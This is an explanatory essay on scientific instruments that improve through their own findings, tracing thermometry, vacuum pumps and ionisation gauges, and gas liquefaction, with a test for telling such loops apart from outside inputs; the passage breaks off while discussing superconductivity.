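# Scientific instruments that improve through the science they make possible

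## What it means for an instrument to improve through its own science

Scientists measure, observe and produce phenomena with instruments such as thermometers, microscopes, telescopes, clocks, vacuum pumps and particle accelerators. Nearly all of these have improved enormously since their invention, often because governments and universities spent more on them and industry supplied better glass, metal and electronics. Sometimes an instrument also makes possible a finding about nature that builders then use to make a better instrument of the same kind. This is an *instrument loop*. Historians and philosophers of science have long known of examples, but it is much less settled how much of the progress of instruments came through such loops, and whether a loop can make progress accelerate without extra money or outside help. People who study artificial intelligence now ask the same thing about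 AI systems that help with the research behind better AI systems.

### The thermometer

The thermometer is a simple example of an instrument and its science depending on each other. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at the University of Cambridge, reconstructed its history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), starting from a puzzle he describes in an interview on The HPS Podcast, *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*. To trust a mercury thermometer, a physicist has to know that mercury expands evenly as it warms. Checking this directly requires a thermometer that is already trustworthy, and deriving it requires a theory of heat, which physicists build from thermometer readings.

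People got past the puzzle without a firm starting point, beginning with their own sense of warmth and cold. The *thermoscope* of the early seventeenth century was a glass tube, without a numbered scale, in which a liquid rose and fell with warmth and cold. People trusted it because it roughly agreed with their sensations. Then they noticed cases where the two disagreed. If one hand has been in hot water and the other in cold, and both are then put into lukewarm water, the first hand feels cold and the second feels warm, but the thermoscope gives a single reading. Investigators trusted the thermoscope over their sensations because it was consistent, although those sensations had been their original reason for believing it.

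To put numbers on the tube, makers needed *fixed points*, phenomena that always occur at the same temperature. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of New York University lecture notes that follows Chang's book chapter by chapter, lists 22 choices of fixed point made between about 1600 and 1771, including melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water a hand could bear.

Boiling water turned out to be a poor fixed point for thermometers. According to Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, the best thermometers still differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water when the Royal Society of London set up a committee on the matter in 1776. Air pressure accounted for part of this, but the water and its vessel mattered too. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, spent four weeks shaking a flask to drive the dissolved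 air out of some water, which then reached 112.2 °C before it boiled. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found in 1812 that water boiled at 101.232 °C in a glass vessel and at 100.000 °C in a metal one. Henry Cavendish recommended hanging the thermometer in the steam instead of the water, and in 1842 François Marcet confirmed that the steam stayed within a few tenths of a degree of 100 °C even when the water was past 105 °C. People had used crudely marked thermometers to discover that the marks were crude, and then chose a better one. Around 1880 John Aitken showed that dust-free steam can cool below its standard temperature without condensing, so the steam point had seemed fixed only because ordinary air happens to contain dust.

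Thermometers that agree at two fixed points can disagree between them. If three thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water are each marked at 0 and 100, the alcohol reads 44 and the water 26 when the mercury reads 50. De Luc tried to find the right liquid by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts, calculating the temperature the mixture should have, and seeing which thermometer came closest. Mercury came closest, but his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. John Dalton, who held a different theory of heat, denied that.

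In results of 1847, Henri Victor Regnault used a more modest test that needed hardly any theory of heat. He checked whether thermometers of one type agreed with one another. When the air thermometer read 350 °C, two mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass read 360.5 °C and 354.0 °C. Two air thermometers containing air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 °C. According to the NYU notes, however, Regnault's air thermometer had mercury thermometers inside it, which he used to measure the temperature of the air in its thin connecting tubes. He therefore relied on the type of instrument he had just discredited to build the better one. Chang defends this on the grounds that the tubes held so little air that an error there could barely affect the result, and that Regnault judged the whole apparatus by the agreement of its final readings.

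Testing for this kind of agreement can rule out a type of thermometer, but it can't prove that the remaining type is right. If two types had each passed the test and still differed from one another, Regnault would have had no way to choose between them.

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature without reference to any substance. He based the definition on Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines, in which the efficiency of a reversible engine depends only on the temperatures of the hot body that supplies the heat and the cold body that receives what is left. In 1848 Thomson defined the degree by the work such an engine delivers and calculated the scale from Regnault's observations. James Joule then persuaded him that an engine converts part of the heat into work, and in 1854 Thomson adopted a simpler definition, in which the ratio of the two temperatures equals the ratio of the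 heat taken in to the heat given out, or T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂.

Nobody can build a perfectly reversible engine, but on the new theory a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would show absolute temperature exactly. The practical task was to measure how far real gases depart from the ideal. Joule and Thomson let gas flow through a narrow opening, which would leave an ideal gas at the same temperature. They used the small temperature change in a real gas to calculate a correction. In the NYU notes, the correction is about 0.04 degrees at 40 °C and 0.41 degrees at 300 °C.

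There is a catch, which is that Joule and Thomson had to take these temperatures with ordinary thermometers, the instruments they meant to correct. A procedure that the notes credit to Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier, with the date 1887, deals with this. Write the gas law as pv = (1 − φ)RT, where p is pressure, v volume, R a constant and φ the small departure from an ideal gas. The Joule–Thomson data give

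φ = 0.001173 (p/p₀)(T₀/T)³

with p₀ the standard pressure and T₀ the absolute temperature of melting ice. The T in this formula is the thing one wants to find, so put in the uncorrected air-thermometer temperature instead. Compute φ, recalibrate the air thermometer with it, put the improved temperature back into the formula and go round again. A little arithmetic explains why this works. Suppose the starting value at 300 °C is wrong by 0.4 degrees. At that temperature and standard pressure φ is only about 0.00013, and the mistake changes φ by about a fifth of one percent. After one round the error from this source has shrunk by a factor of more than two thousand, to well under a thousandth of a degree.

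### Why the circle is not vicious

Chang calls this pattern *epistemic iteration*. People start from knowledge they have reason to doubt, use it to investigate, and then use the results to refine or correct it. A circular argument is vicious when the conclusion is its own only support. In thermometry, the earlier standards made possible measurements that could contradict them, and several times did. In the NYU notes, Chang compares this to his scratched glasses, through which he can see well enough to notice the scratches. He found the same pattern in microscopy, where researchers first accepted the electron microscope because its pictures matched those of strong light microscopes, and then used it to see things that no light microscope could show.

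Epistemic iteration is not guaranteed to succeed. The notes compare it to Newton's method for solving equations, which starts with a guess, uses the slope of the curve there to get a better guess, and repeats. If the first guess is bad, the sequence may never settle. Joule and Thomson stopped after a single correction. Strictly, someone had to show for each gas that further corrections keep shrinking, and that thermometers with different gases all end up on the same scale. Chang accepts that some iterations reach a dead end, and gives alchemy as his example.

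Philosophers also disagree about what "better" means here. Chang measures progress by virtues such as consistency and precision. He refuses to call it a closer approach to the truth, since nobody can check a thermometer against temperature itself. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic loops and measurement realism*, accepts the loops but rejects that conclusion. He cites cases where procedures with different theoretical assumptions give the same number. Early twentieth-century physicists worked out Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole of any substance, from the jostling of specks in a liquid, the electric charge on oil drops, the radiation of hot bodies and the blue of the sky. They had not assumed the value, and the methods had different weaknesses, so their agreement must be due partly to the world itself.

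Isaac's argument seems right, at least as a practical guide. Instruments of one lineage can agree because they share a mistake, so a match with an instrument that works on another principle is stronger evidence of improvement. Claude Pouillet had this stronger evidence when he measured the freezing point of mercury at around −40 °C with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple (a pair of joined metals that produces a voltage when the joints differ in temperature).

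### Three links and a test

An instrument loop has three steps. Researchers use an instrument to make a finding, someone turns the finding into a design principle (a rule for how such an instrument should be built or read), and builders apply the principle to make a better instrument. In gas thermometry, the finding was the small temperature change in the Joule–Thomson experiment, the principle was the correction φ, and the better instrument was an air thermometer recalibrated with it. In *Discovery and Instrumentation*, Borg (2019) describes the idea in terms of labour, where work can leave a surplus, and when that surplus is itself a means of production, the next round of work starts better equipped.

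Chang admits that anyone who has the concept of iteration tends to see it everywhere, and wonders whether he is overusing it himself. So the idea needs a test that can come out negative. The test is whether researchers obtained the knowledge behind an improvement with the same kind of instrument, or an earlier version of it. If they did, the improvement is a *closed link*. If the knowledge, material, component or money came from somewhere else, it is an *outside input*.

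The move to the steam point counts as thermometry improving through its own science, and so does the Joule–Thomson correction. Thomson's absolute scale is a mixed case, because it combined Carnot's theory, which came from reasoning about engines, with numbers from Regnault's thermometry. Pouillet's thermocouple rested on research into electricity, so it was an outside input to thermometry. Regnault's glass came from glassmakers, but he learned from thermometer readings how much the kind of glass matters.

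Whether an improvement passes the test depends heavily on how broadly one defines "this kind of instrument". Mercury and air thermometers do the same job and both rely on expansion by heat, so it seems fair to count them as one kind. If the kind includes all laboratory apparatus, nearly every improvement passes, but almost none does if it includes only mercury thermometers in ordinary glass. Anyone applying the test should define the kind before looking at the cases. Even an improvement that passes might have arrived anyway by some other route.

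Some kinds of progress resemble a loop but fail the test. An observatory that uses a larger grant to order a larger mirror of the same design gets a better telescope, but it has used nothing that astronomers learned with telescopes. Such purchases would increase for as long as budgets did, and would accelerate if budgets did. Similarly, a laboratory that buys a detector developed by a company for other customers may improve overnight through someone else's research. Tools from one science also often help another. Chemists use thermometers to identify substances by their melting points, which helps chemistry but does not improve thermometers.

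### Technology and the knowledge beneath it

The economic historian Joel Mokyr makes a similar but broader claim. In *Long-term Economic growth and the History of Technology*, Mokyr (2003) separates propositional knowledge, which is about how nature behaves, from prescriptive knowledge, which consists of instructions for doing things. Every technique rests on some knowledge of nature, its *epistemic base*. In his account, this base was usually too thin before 1750 to keep technical progress going. People made iron without metallurgy and dyes without organic chemistry. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), Mokyr argues that new techniques, including scientific instruments, also enlarge the knowledge of nature, which makes further techniques possible.

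Mokyr (2005), in *The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth*, adds that if the Industrial Revolution had only spread and polished existing practice, it would have run into diminishing returns and fizzled out. This suggests that an instrument and its science keep improving each other only while each round yields knowledge that the next can use. The economist Nathan Rosenberg and the historian of science Derek Price had argued that causation runs mainly from technology to science. Mokyr answers that both may depend on a third set of factors, which he looks for in the Enlightenment's drive to gather and spread useful knowledge. Similarly, if telescopes and astronomy improve together, each may be helping the other, or a generous patron may be paying for both.

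### What each kind of evidence can show

Several kinds of evidence help to tell these possibilities apart, and all have gaps. In a case history, a historian can follow one finding into one design and apply the closed-link test directly. Historians tend to write up the striking cases, though, so case histories are a poor guide to how common loops are. A *performance record*, a dated series of the best value reached on one measure such as beam energy or clock accuracy, shows how fast performance improved and whether the pace changed, but not why. Tracing components back to their makers shows how much of a machine came from outside, but not how much each part mattered to the result. Historians' arguments over whether tools or ideas start scientific revolutions can suggest mechanisms, but each scholar picks the examples. Counts of discoveries that depended on new instruments cover many cases,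 but only the link from instrument to finding. A *natural experiment* uses an outside event to compare researchers who gained or lost a tool with others who did not. It gives the best evidence of cause and effect, though usually for one tool over a limited period. Operating records can show where work piles up at one facility, for instance when data come in faster than people can analyse them, but other facilities may differ. Economists can use a growth model to work out what follows from a given *loop strength*, the percentage rise in the rate of improvement that a one percent rise in the level already reached would cause if outside inputs stayed the same. The model's results are only as good as the estimate of that number.

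## Case history: vacuum pumps, gas discharges and vacuum tubes

Vacuum apparatus is a harder case than thermometers, which improved over two centuries with little money behind them, because its history runs through lamp factories and radio companies as well as physics laboratories. For the closed-link test, the kind of instrument is apparatus for producing and measuring a vacuum, meaning pumps and pressure gauges. Lamps, X-ray tubes and radio tubes contain a vacuum, but people build them for other purposes, so they don't count. The usual unit of pressure is the *torr*, the pressure of a column of mercury one millimetre high. Atmospheric pressure is 760 torr.

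### From the piston to falling mercury

Otto von Guericke, the burgomaster of Magdeburg, first tried to make a vacuum in the 1640s with a water pump. According to Redhead's *History of Vacuum Devices*, two strong men pumped the water out of a caulked wooden barrel while air rushed in noisily through the pores of the wood. Guericke then pumped air directly out of a copper sphere, which collapsed, and succeeded with a rounder one. In 1658–9 Robert Hooke built an improved pump to Robert Boyle's design. Boyle put a mercury pressure gauge inside the evacuated jar and reached about 6 torr, less than one percent of an atmosphere.

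A piston pump draws air from the vessel into a cylinder, then a valve shuts and the piston pushes that air outside. Each stroke removes the same fraction of what remains, so in principle the pressure should keep falling. In practice air leaks in, and some air always stays in the gap between the piston and the end of the cylinder. Suppose this gap is a hundredth of the cylinder's volume and holds air at atmospheric pressure. When the piston draws back, the trapped air expands a hundredfold and fills the cylinder at 7.6 torr, so no more air flows out of a vessel already at that pressure.

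Francis Hauksbee's two-cylinder pump of 1704 reached 1.9 torr, and the pump that won first prize at London's Great Exhibition of 1851 reached 0.5 torr, a nearly fourfold improvement in 147 years. According to Redhead, progress was slow because the mechanical experiments of the time did not need a better vacuum, and much of the pumps' use was for entertainment.

Julius Plücker, a physicist in Bonn, needed a better pump to study electric discharges in thin gas. At his request, his glassblower, Heinrich Geissler, built one in 1855 that used liquid mercury as the piston. Raising a reservoir drives the mercury up through a glass chamber and pushes the gas out past a valve. Lowering the reservoir leaves an empty space, and more gas expands into it from the vessel. The mercury fills every corner of the chamber, which removes the gap that a solid piston leaves. Geissler's pump reached 0.1 torr, though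 it was slow and tedious to work.

Hermann Sprengel, a German chemist in London, simplified this in 1865. Chemistry World's *It has long been said that nature abhors a vacuum* explains that mercury in his pump runs past a side branch and down a narrow tube in separate drops, each carrying off a little air from the vessel. When almost no air was left, the drops made a steady knocking sound. Sprengel could only guess that he had reached a pressure of about a millionth of an atmosphere, or roughly 10⁻³ torr.

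In 1874 Herbert McLeod invented a gauge for measuring very low pressures. It traps a sample of the thin gas and uses mercury to squeeze it into a much smaller volume, where the pressure is large enough to read. By Boyle's law, pressure times volume stays constant, so shrinking the volume by a factor of 100,000 raises a pressure of 10⁻⁵ torr to 1 torr, which shows as a one-millimetre difference in mercury height. Boyle had established the law with mercury in glass tubes, essentially pressure gauges, while defending his air-pump experiments against a critic. His work with an early pump and simple gauges thus led to a better gauge two centuries later.

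William Crookes and his assistant Charles Gimingham then greatly improved the Sprengel pump. They replaced rubber tubing with ground-glass joints and heated the apparatus to drive gas out of its walls. With seven fall tubes running at once, they reached about 2 × 10⁻⁵ torr. To reach such a pressure, an operator had to lift ten kilograms of mercury by hand over and over, and evacuating a six-litre vessel took about six hours, according to the chapter *The History of Vacuum Science and Vacuum Technology* in the *Handbook of Vacuum Technology* (2008). By 1894 Georg Kahlbaum had reached 3 × 10⁻⁶ torr with a Sprengel pump.

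### Why a lower pressure matters

The *mean free path* is the average distance a particle travels between collisions. For molecules of a single gas, kinetic theory gives

λ = kT / (√2 π d² p)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature, d the diameter of a molecule and p the pressure. The important part is that λ is inversely proportional to p. For air at room temperature it is about 5 cm at 10⁻³ torr and about 50 m at 10⁻⁶ torr. An electron is so small and fast that it goes nearly six times further than a molecule does.

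| Date | Pump | Lowest pressure (torr) | Mean free path in air |
|---|---|---|---|
| c. 1660 | Boyle and Hooke, piston | 6 | 0.008 mm |
| 1704 | Hauksbee, double piston | 1.9 | 0.03 mm |
| 1851 | Great Exhibition prize pump | 0.5 | 0.1 mm |
| 1855 | Geissler, mercury piston | 0.1 | 0.5 mm |
| 1884 | Gimingham, seven Sprengel tubes | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 m |
| 1894 | Kahlbaum, Sprengel | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 17 m |

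In about thirty years the mean free path grew from less than a millimetre to more than the length of any tube on a laboratory bench. At that point particles mostly cross the tube without hitting anything. The last two rows probably overstate the vacuum, because a McLeod gauge can't register vapours that condense when compressed, such as water, which Redhead mentions. Mercury has a vapour pressure of about 10⁻³ torr at room temperature, so a mercury pump without a cold trap fills the vessel with vapour that the gauge doesn't measure.

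### What the better vacuum revealed

Hauksbee had seen gas glow in an electrical discharge early in the eighteenth century. With Geissler's pump, physicists could thin the gas until the glow moved from the gas to the glass wall. In 1858, three years after the pump, Plücker found that a magnet shifts this glow. Johann Hittorf then showed that an object placed between the cathode (the negative electrode) and the glass casts a sharp shadow. Something was therefore travelling in straight lines from the cathode, and physicists named it *cathode rays*.

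In 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen reported that a discharge tube pumped below about 0.0075 torr gives off radiation that passes through air, flesh and thin metal sheets, which he named X-rays. At that pressure an electron's mean free path is around four centimetres, and longer for the fast electrons in a high-voltage tube. Many of these electrons therefore hit the glass at nearly full speed and produce X-rays as they suddenly stop.

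The most famous case where vacuum made the difference is the test of whether cathode rays are streams of negatively charged particles. If they are, an electric field between two metal plates should bend them. Heinrich Hertz tried this in 1883, saw no steady deflection, and concluded that the rays were not charged particles. J. J. Thomson repeated the experiment in Cambridge and at first got the same result. The rays were ionising the residual gas, and the ions (charged atoms and molecules) moved towards the plates and cancelled the field between them. In 1897, after pumping out more of the gas, Thomson saw the rays bend, even with only two volts across the plates.

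Thomson could now measure the particles' ratio of charge to mass, e/m. An electric field E pushes a particle of charge e with a force eE, and a magnetic field B pushes it with a force evB, where v is its speed. When the two forces balance, v = E/B. Once v is known, e/m can be calculated from how much one field alone bends the particles' path. Thomson's value was about a thousand times larger than the ratio for a hydrogen ion, which suggested a particle far lighter than any atom.

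The better pump removed the main piece of evidence against the particle view, but physicists might have found the electron without it. Thomson had a second method, which used the rays' magnetic bending and the heat and charge they delivered. Emil Wiechert and Walter Kaufmann also worked from magnetic bending in the same year.

### Pumps built on the physics of thin gases

So far the pump had contributed much more to physics than physics had to the pump. This changed with Wolfgang Gaede, a physicist at Freiburg. In 1905 he introduced a rotary mercury pump that could run on an electric motor and was about ten times faster than a Sprengel pump.

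The Danish physicist Martin Knudsen used a Gaede pump to study how gases flow through long, narrow tubes, and published the work in 1909. When the gas is thick, its molecules mostly collide with one another, and it flows much like a liquid. When the mean free path is much longer than the tube is wide, the molecules collide almost only with the walls. Gaede used a finding from this work, that a molecule which hits a wall stays there briefly and then leaves in a direction unrelated to the one it came from. If the wall is moving fast, the molecule leaves with some of the wall's motion. At a meeting in 1912 he presented a *molecular pump*, in which a cylinder spinning inside a close-fitting case sweeps gas along. Using one, Saul Dushman measured a pressure of 4 × 10⁻⁷ torr.

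This is a very clear example of the loop, with each step on record: a pump, a finding made with that pump, and a new type of pump based on the finding. But the new pump was unreliable, and it needed a gap of about 0.02 mm between the spinning part and the case, which was too fine for the workshops of the time. Willi Becker made the principle practical only in 1958, some 45 years after the physics was ready, with the *turbomolecular pump*, which tolerated wider gaps.

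Gaede's next pump, the *diffusion pump* of 1915, had no moving parts. Boiling mercury produces a fast stream of vapour. Gas molecules from the vessel wander into the stream, and the heavy mercury atoms knock them towards the outlet, where an ordinary pump removes them. The vapour condenses on a cold wall and runs back into the boiler. Gaede announced the pump in a paper on how gases diffuse through mercury vapour at low pressure, so here too the finding and the device came from the same low-pressure laboratory. In 1916 Irving Langmuir, a chemist at General Electric, designed a version with a large nozzle that pumped much faster, and manufacturers quickly took it up. He also placed a trap cooled with liquid air between pump and vessel to freeze out stray mercury. Lafferty (1981), in *Vacuum*, reports that this combination reached pressures as low as 10⁻⁷ torr. In 1928 Cecil Burch replaced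 mercury with oils that hardly evaporate at room temperature.

### The tube that became a gauge

Meanwhile, inventors had put the electron to commercial use. In 1883 Thomas Edison noticed that current could flow through the vacuum of a lamp from the hot filament to a separate piece of metal. In 1904 John Ambrose Fleming, who had advised Edison's company in London, used this effect to make a detector of radio signals, the *Fleming valve*, which passes current in only one direction. Around 1906 Lee de Forest in the United States added a third electrode, a wire grid between the filament and the positive plate. A small change in the grid's voltage produces a large change in the current, so the three-electrode tube, or *triode*, can amplify.

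The path from Thomson's experiment to radio was not direct. Edison made his observation fourteen years before that experiment, and de Forest thought that his tube needed some gas to work. Lafferty notes that inventors of early tubes often used a poor vacuum to their advantage. In Röntgen's type of X-ray tube, the gas supplied the current, so current, voltage and gas pressure all depended on one another. A radiologist might therefore keep several tubes at different pressures to get X-rays of different energies.

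Harold Arnold at Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of AT&T, and Langmuir at General Electric attributed the tube's erratic behaviour at higher voltages to electrons ionising the gas inside it. With almost all the gas removed, electrons from the filament repel those behind them, and the current is proportional to the voltage to the power 3/2, with a constant that depends on the shape of the tube. Engineers could then calculate how a tube would behave. By 1913 both companies had hard-vacuum triodes, and in the same year William Coolidge, also at General Electric, made a highly evacuated X-ray tube with a hot tungsten filament. Redhead reports that tube makers used Gaede's molecular pump until the diffusion pump became available.

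Vacuum apparatus in turn gained a new gauge from the effect that Arnold and Langmuir wanted to get rid of. Leftover gas in a triode produces ions, and the ions can be used to measure how much gas there is. Otto von Baeyer showed this in 1909, but nobody followed it up until Oliver Buckley of Western Electric did in 1916. *Method and apparatus for measuring gas-pressures* (Buckley, 1921), the patent that followed, describes the gauge. Electrons flow from a hot filament to a positive electrode. A third electrode, the *collector*, is kept about ten volts more negative than the filament, so no electrons can reach it. In a perfect vacuum its current would be zero. When gas is present, the electrons knock electrons off its molecules, and the resulting positive ions drift to the collector. The collector current is proportional to the amount of gas.

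Buckley's gauge gave continuous readings and could detect mercury vapour, but it had to be calibrated against another gauge at higher pressures. Its user had to assume that the current remained proportional to pressure below that range.

The triode gauge seems to pass the closed-link test only in part. Its principle, that electrons ionise gas, seems to count as a closed link because it came from discharge research, which had depended on pumps and gauges since Geissler. The triode itself seems to be an outside input because it came from radio, and vacuum physicists had little development work to do because another industry had already done it.

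### A floor that was not there

With triode gauges and diffusion pumps, R. G. Sherwood measured 2 × 10⁻⁸ torr in 1918. For about the next thirty years, gauges on almost every vacuum system read about 10⁻⁸ torr at best, however carefully its builders had baked and cleaned it. Most people blamed the pumps. Redhead notes that manufacturers published curves in which the speed of a diffusion pump dropped to zero at 10⁻⁸ torr, and some still did so in the 1960s.

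By the late 1930s there was good evidence against this. A clean metal surface in a vacuum picks up gas, which alters how easily it gives off electrons. According to Lafferty, contamination takes a few seconds at 10⁻⁶ torr. Molecules arrive at a rate proportional to the pressure, so at 10⁻⁸ torr it should take some minutes. Jousten reports in *Ultrahigh vacuum gauges* that the surfaces changed much too slowly for the pressures the gauges showed. The surface was in effect a second gauge that worked on a different principle, the sort of check that Isaac's argument about measurement favours. But it could only show that the triode was wrong, not what the pressure was or why the triode misread it.

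Wayne Nottingham of MIT proposed the reason in 1947. When the gauge's electrons strike the positive grid, they produce low-energy X-rays. Some of these hit the collector and knock electrons out of it. An electron leaving the collector looks the same on the meter as a positive ion arriving.

A little algebra shows why no amount of cleaning helped. Let I be the electron current, p the true pressure and S the gauge's sensitivity. The ion current is S·I·p. The false current is also proportional to I, so call it a·I, where a depends on the shape of the gauge. Whoever reads the meter divides the total by S·I and gets

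p(read) = p + a/S

The term a/S is the lowest possible reading. Raising the electron current doesn't reduce it, because both currents increase by the same factor. Better pumping lowers p but not a/S, so at a reading of 10⁻⁸ torr the real pressure could be almost any lower value.

The solution was to reduce a without reducing S. In the old gauge the collector was a large cylinder around the other electrodes, so it caught most of the X-rays. In 1950 Robert Bayard and Daniel Alpert at Westinghouse moved the filament outside the grid and made the collector a fine wire down the middle, 0.175 mm thick in Lafferty's account. Few X-rays hit such a thin wire, but it still collects most of the ions, because they form inside the positive grid, where the wire is the only negative electrode. Alpert's *Ultrahigh Vacuum* gives the new limit as 5 or 6 × 10⁻¹¹ torr. Existing pumps turned out to reach far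 lower pressures than anyone had been able to measure, and Alpert's group could now keep a surface clean for hours, days or even weeks.

Vacuum research led to the discovery of X-rays, vacuum measurements revealed the fault, and fixing it produced a better vacuum gauge. This closed link is probably the most important one in the story, but it came very late. Redhead found that by the late 1930s engineers of high-power radio tubes already understood that soft X-rays from the anode knock electrons out of the grid. They worked closely with gauge researchers in other ways but apparently never discussed this with them. For roughly a decade, the main thing holding back progress was that this known fact had not reached the gauge researchers.

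Like Bayard and Alpert, J. J. Lander of Bell Laboratories was close to an answer. *Technical Publications by Bell System Authors* lists a July 1950 note in which he described a gauge that could read pressures more than a hundred times lower than the usual limit. Without the Westinghouse gauge, the field would most likely have had another within a year or so.

### Later rounds, with smaller gains

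By 1963 nearly every good pumping method could reach or go below the lowest pressure that the Bayard–Alpert gauge could measure, so gauges were again limiting the measurements. Redhead, who both built gauges and wrote their history, separated the ion current from the X-ray current by adding an electrode that varies the first and presumably leaves the second unchanged. With this gauge he found that letting in oxygen or carbon monoxide raised the false current by a factor of ten to a hundred. Alpert's group traced the effect to gas stuck to the grid. Electrons striking the grid release ions from that gas, and the ions knock electrons out of the collector. The finding cast doubt on Redhead's gauge under those conditions, since its method depended on the false current coming from X-rays. Designers later moved the collector out of sight of the grid, which reduces the errors from both X-rays and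 these ions.

However, the gains got smaller. In 1963 Alpert gave the lowest direct measurement as about 4 × 10⁻¹³ torr, and in 1981 Lafferty still put the lowest attainable pressure at around 10⁻¹³ torr. He thought that research since 1965 on how gases stick to surfaces and move through them had improved understanding and refined existing equipment, but had led to no basically new concepts. One reason may be that few people needed lower pressures, since 10⁻¹⁰ torr already gives surface physicists many hours with a clean surface.

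### Demand and money from lamps and radio

The clearest outside input was the market for lamps and tubes. Edison's system for evacuating lamps in the 1870s used two Sprengel pumps, a Geissler pump and a McLeod gauge, all of which came from the physics laboratory. Workers had to operate the pumps by hand, which was far too slow for a factory. H. A. Fleuss's oil-sealed piston pump of 1892 and Gaede's rotary pump could both run from a motor and sold widely to the lamp industry. Langmuir and Coolidge worked for a company that made lamps, and Buckley for one that made telephone equipment. Alpert credits the breakthrough of around 1950 to MIT and three industrial laboratories, General Electric, Bell and Westinghouse.

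Still, industry mostly paid for speed and convenience, and researchers reached the lowest pressures first. Edison's pumps reached about 10⁻³ torr, some fifty times the pressure Crookes and Gimingham achieved. Lafferty gives 10⁻⁶ torr as the routine industrial pressure during the Second World War, a level laboratories had reached by 1900. Many lamps and radio tubes got much of their final vacuum from *getters*, chemically active materials sealed inside to soak up the remaining gas, and these mattered more than the original pumping. The steep fall in pressure also began before there was a lamp industry to pay for it. Plücker's discharge experiments and Crookes's research came first, which suggests that scientific demand started the acceleration and industry then spread the pumps and made them faster.

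After 1950 some of the demand came from governments. Alpert says that the American fusion programme, Project Sherwood, greatly sped up the development of large all-metal vacuum systems. By 1963 engineers were building chambers that could hold a whole satellite for testing, and in some cases the rocket as well. Alpert says that such systems could be built to almost any size if there was enough money.

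## Case history: from liquefied gases to superconducting magnets

Low-temperature research took its vacuum pumps from the tradition just described, because a liquid gets colder when a pump removes the vapour above it. For the closed-link test, liquefiers, refrigerators and insulated vessels count as one kind of instrument, apparatus for reaching and holding low temperatures. Superconducting magnets came out of this research but do a different job, so they count only where they help to make something colder. Laser cooling, which works on thin gases of atoms, is a separate subject. Temperatures are given in kelvin (K), which count from absolute zero. Ice melts at 273 K.

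### Why each gas needed the one before it

In 1877 Louis-Paul Cailletet, a French engineer, compressed oxygen and suddenly released the pressure. The expansion cooled the gas enough for a mist of liquid oxygen to appear briefly. In 1883 Zygmunt Wróblewski and Karol Olszewski in Kraków produced liquid oxygen that stayed liquid in its tube.

To make a liquid in quantity, it is easier to let gas flow steadily through a valve or porous plug, as Joule and Thomson had done to correct their thermometers. Whether this cools the gas depends on its starting temperature. Molecules that move apart against their mutual attraction lose speed. But in a hot gas they also collide hard and push each other away, and expansion turns that repulsion into speed. At low pressure, the equation for real gases that the Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals proposed gives the temperature drop per unit of pressure drop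 as

μ = (2a/RT − b) / C

where a measures the attraction, b the size of the molecules, R is the gas constant and C the heat capacity at constant pressure. The gas cools only if T is below 2a/Rb, its *inversion temperature*. The same equation puts the *critical temperature*, above which no pressure can liquefy the gas, at 8a/27Rb. The inversion temperature should therefore be 6.75 times the critical temperature. For helium this predicts 35 K, and the measured value is about 40 K.

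| Gas | Inversion temperature (K) | Critical temperature (K) | Boiling point (K) | Coldest the pumped liquid gets (K) | Lasting liquid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 764 | 155 | 90 | 54 | 1883 |
| Hydrogen | 190 | 33 | 20 | 14 | 1898 |
| Helium | 40 | 5.2 | 4.2 | about 1 | 1908 |

Air cools when it expands at room temperature, but only slightly on each pass. In 1895 Carl von Linde and William Hampson independently used the expanded gas to cool the incoming gas, so that each portion started colder than the last. Hydrogen warms when it expands at room temperature. *Hydrogen storage and compression* (2017) gives its inversion temperature, below which expansion cools it, as about 190 K, so something else has to cool it below that temperature first.

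In the older method, the cascade, one liquid evaporates under a pump and cools the next gas until it liquefies. Oxygen could not be used to liquefy hydrogen this way, because oxygen freezes at 54 K and hydrogen doesn't liquefy above 33 K. But 54 K is far below hydrogen's inversion temperature, so expanding the hydrogen could cool it the rest of the way. James Dewar did this in London in 1898, with liquid air as the coolant, and collected 20 cubic centimetres of liquid hydrogen before frozen air blocked his pipes. There is a similar gap between hydrogen, which freezes at 14 K, and helium, which doesn't liquefy above 5.2 K.

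Nobody knew helium's critical temperature when Dewar expanded cold helium in 1901 and saw no mist. Olszewski tried again in 1905 and suggested that liquefying it might be impossible. According to van Delft (2008), in *Little cup of helium, big science*, measurements by Heike Kamerlingh Onnes in Leiden settled the matter. He measured how helium's pressure and volume were related at temperatures from 373 K down to 14 K, using liquid hydrogen to reach the lowest. From these measurements he calculated a critical temperature of 5.3 K, which meant that expanding helium from 14 K could liquefy it. Van der Waals had shown that gases behave roughly alike once their pressures and temperatures are scaled by their critical values. Kamerlingh Onnes used this rule to design a helium liquefier as a small copy of his hydrogen one.

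On 10 July 1908 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes's team made 20 litres of liquid hydrogen by early afternoon and then circulated helium through their new apparatus. They were down to the last flask of hydrogen when the thermometer settled near 4 K. A visiting colleague remarked that the thermometer seemed to be standing in a liquid, which proved to be 60 millilitres of liquid helium.

Using one cold liquid to make a colder one isn't a closed link by itself, because the first liquid supplies cooling but no knowledge. Kamerlingh Onnes's helium measurements were a closed link, since he made them in a low-temperature bath and learned from them that the next machine could work. The scaling rule was an outside input from the theory of gases.

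### Superconductivity and the first magnets

Kamerlingh Onnes next studied the electrical resistance of metals, partly because it could be used to measure temperature. Lord Kelvin had predicted that the electrons in a metal would freeze to the atoms near absolute zero, so its resistance would become infinite. Platinum's resistance instead levelled off, which Kamerlingh Onnes blamed on impurities. He expected very pure mercury to lose its resistance gradually.

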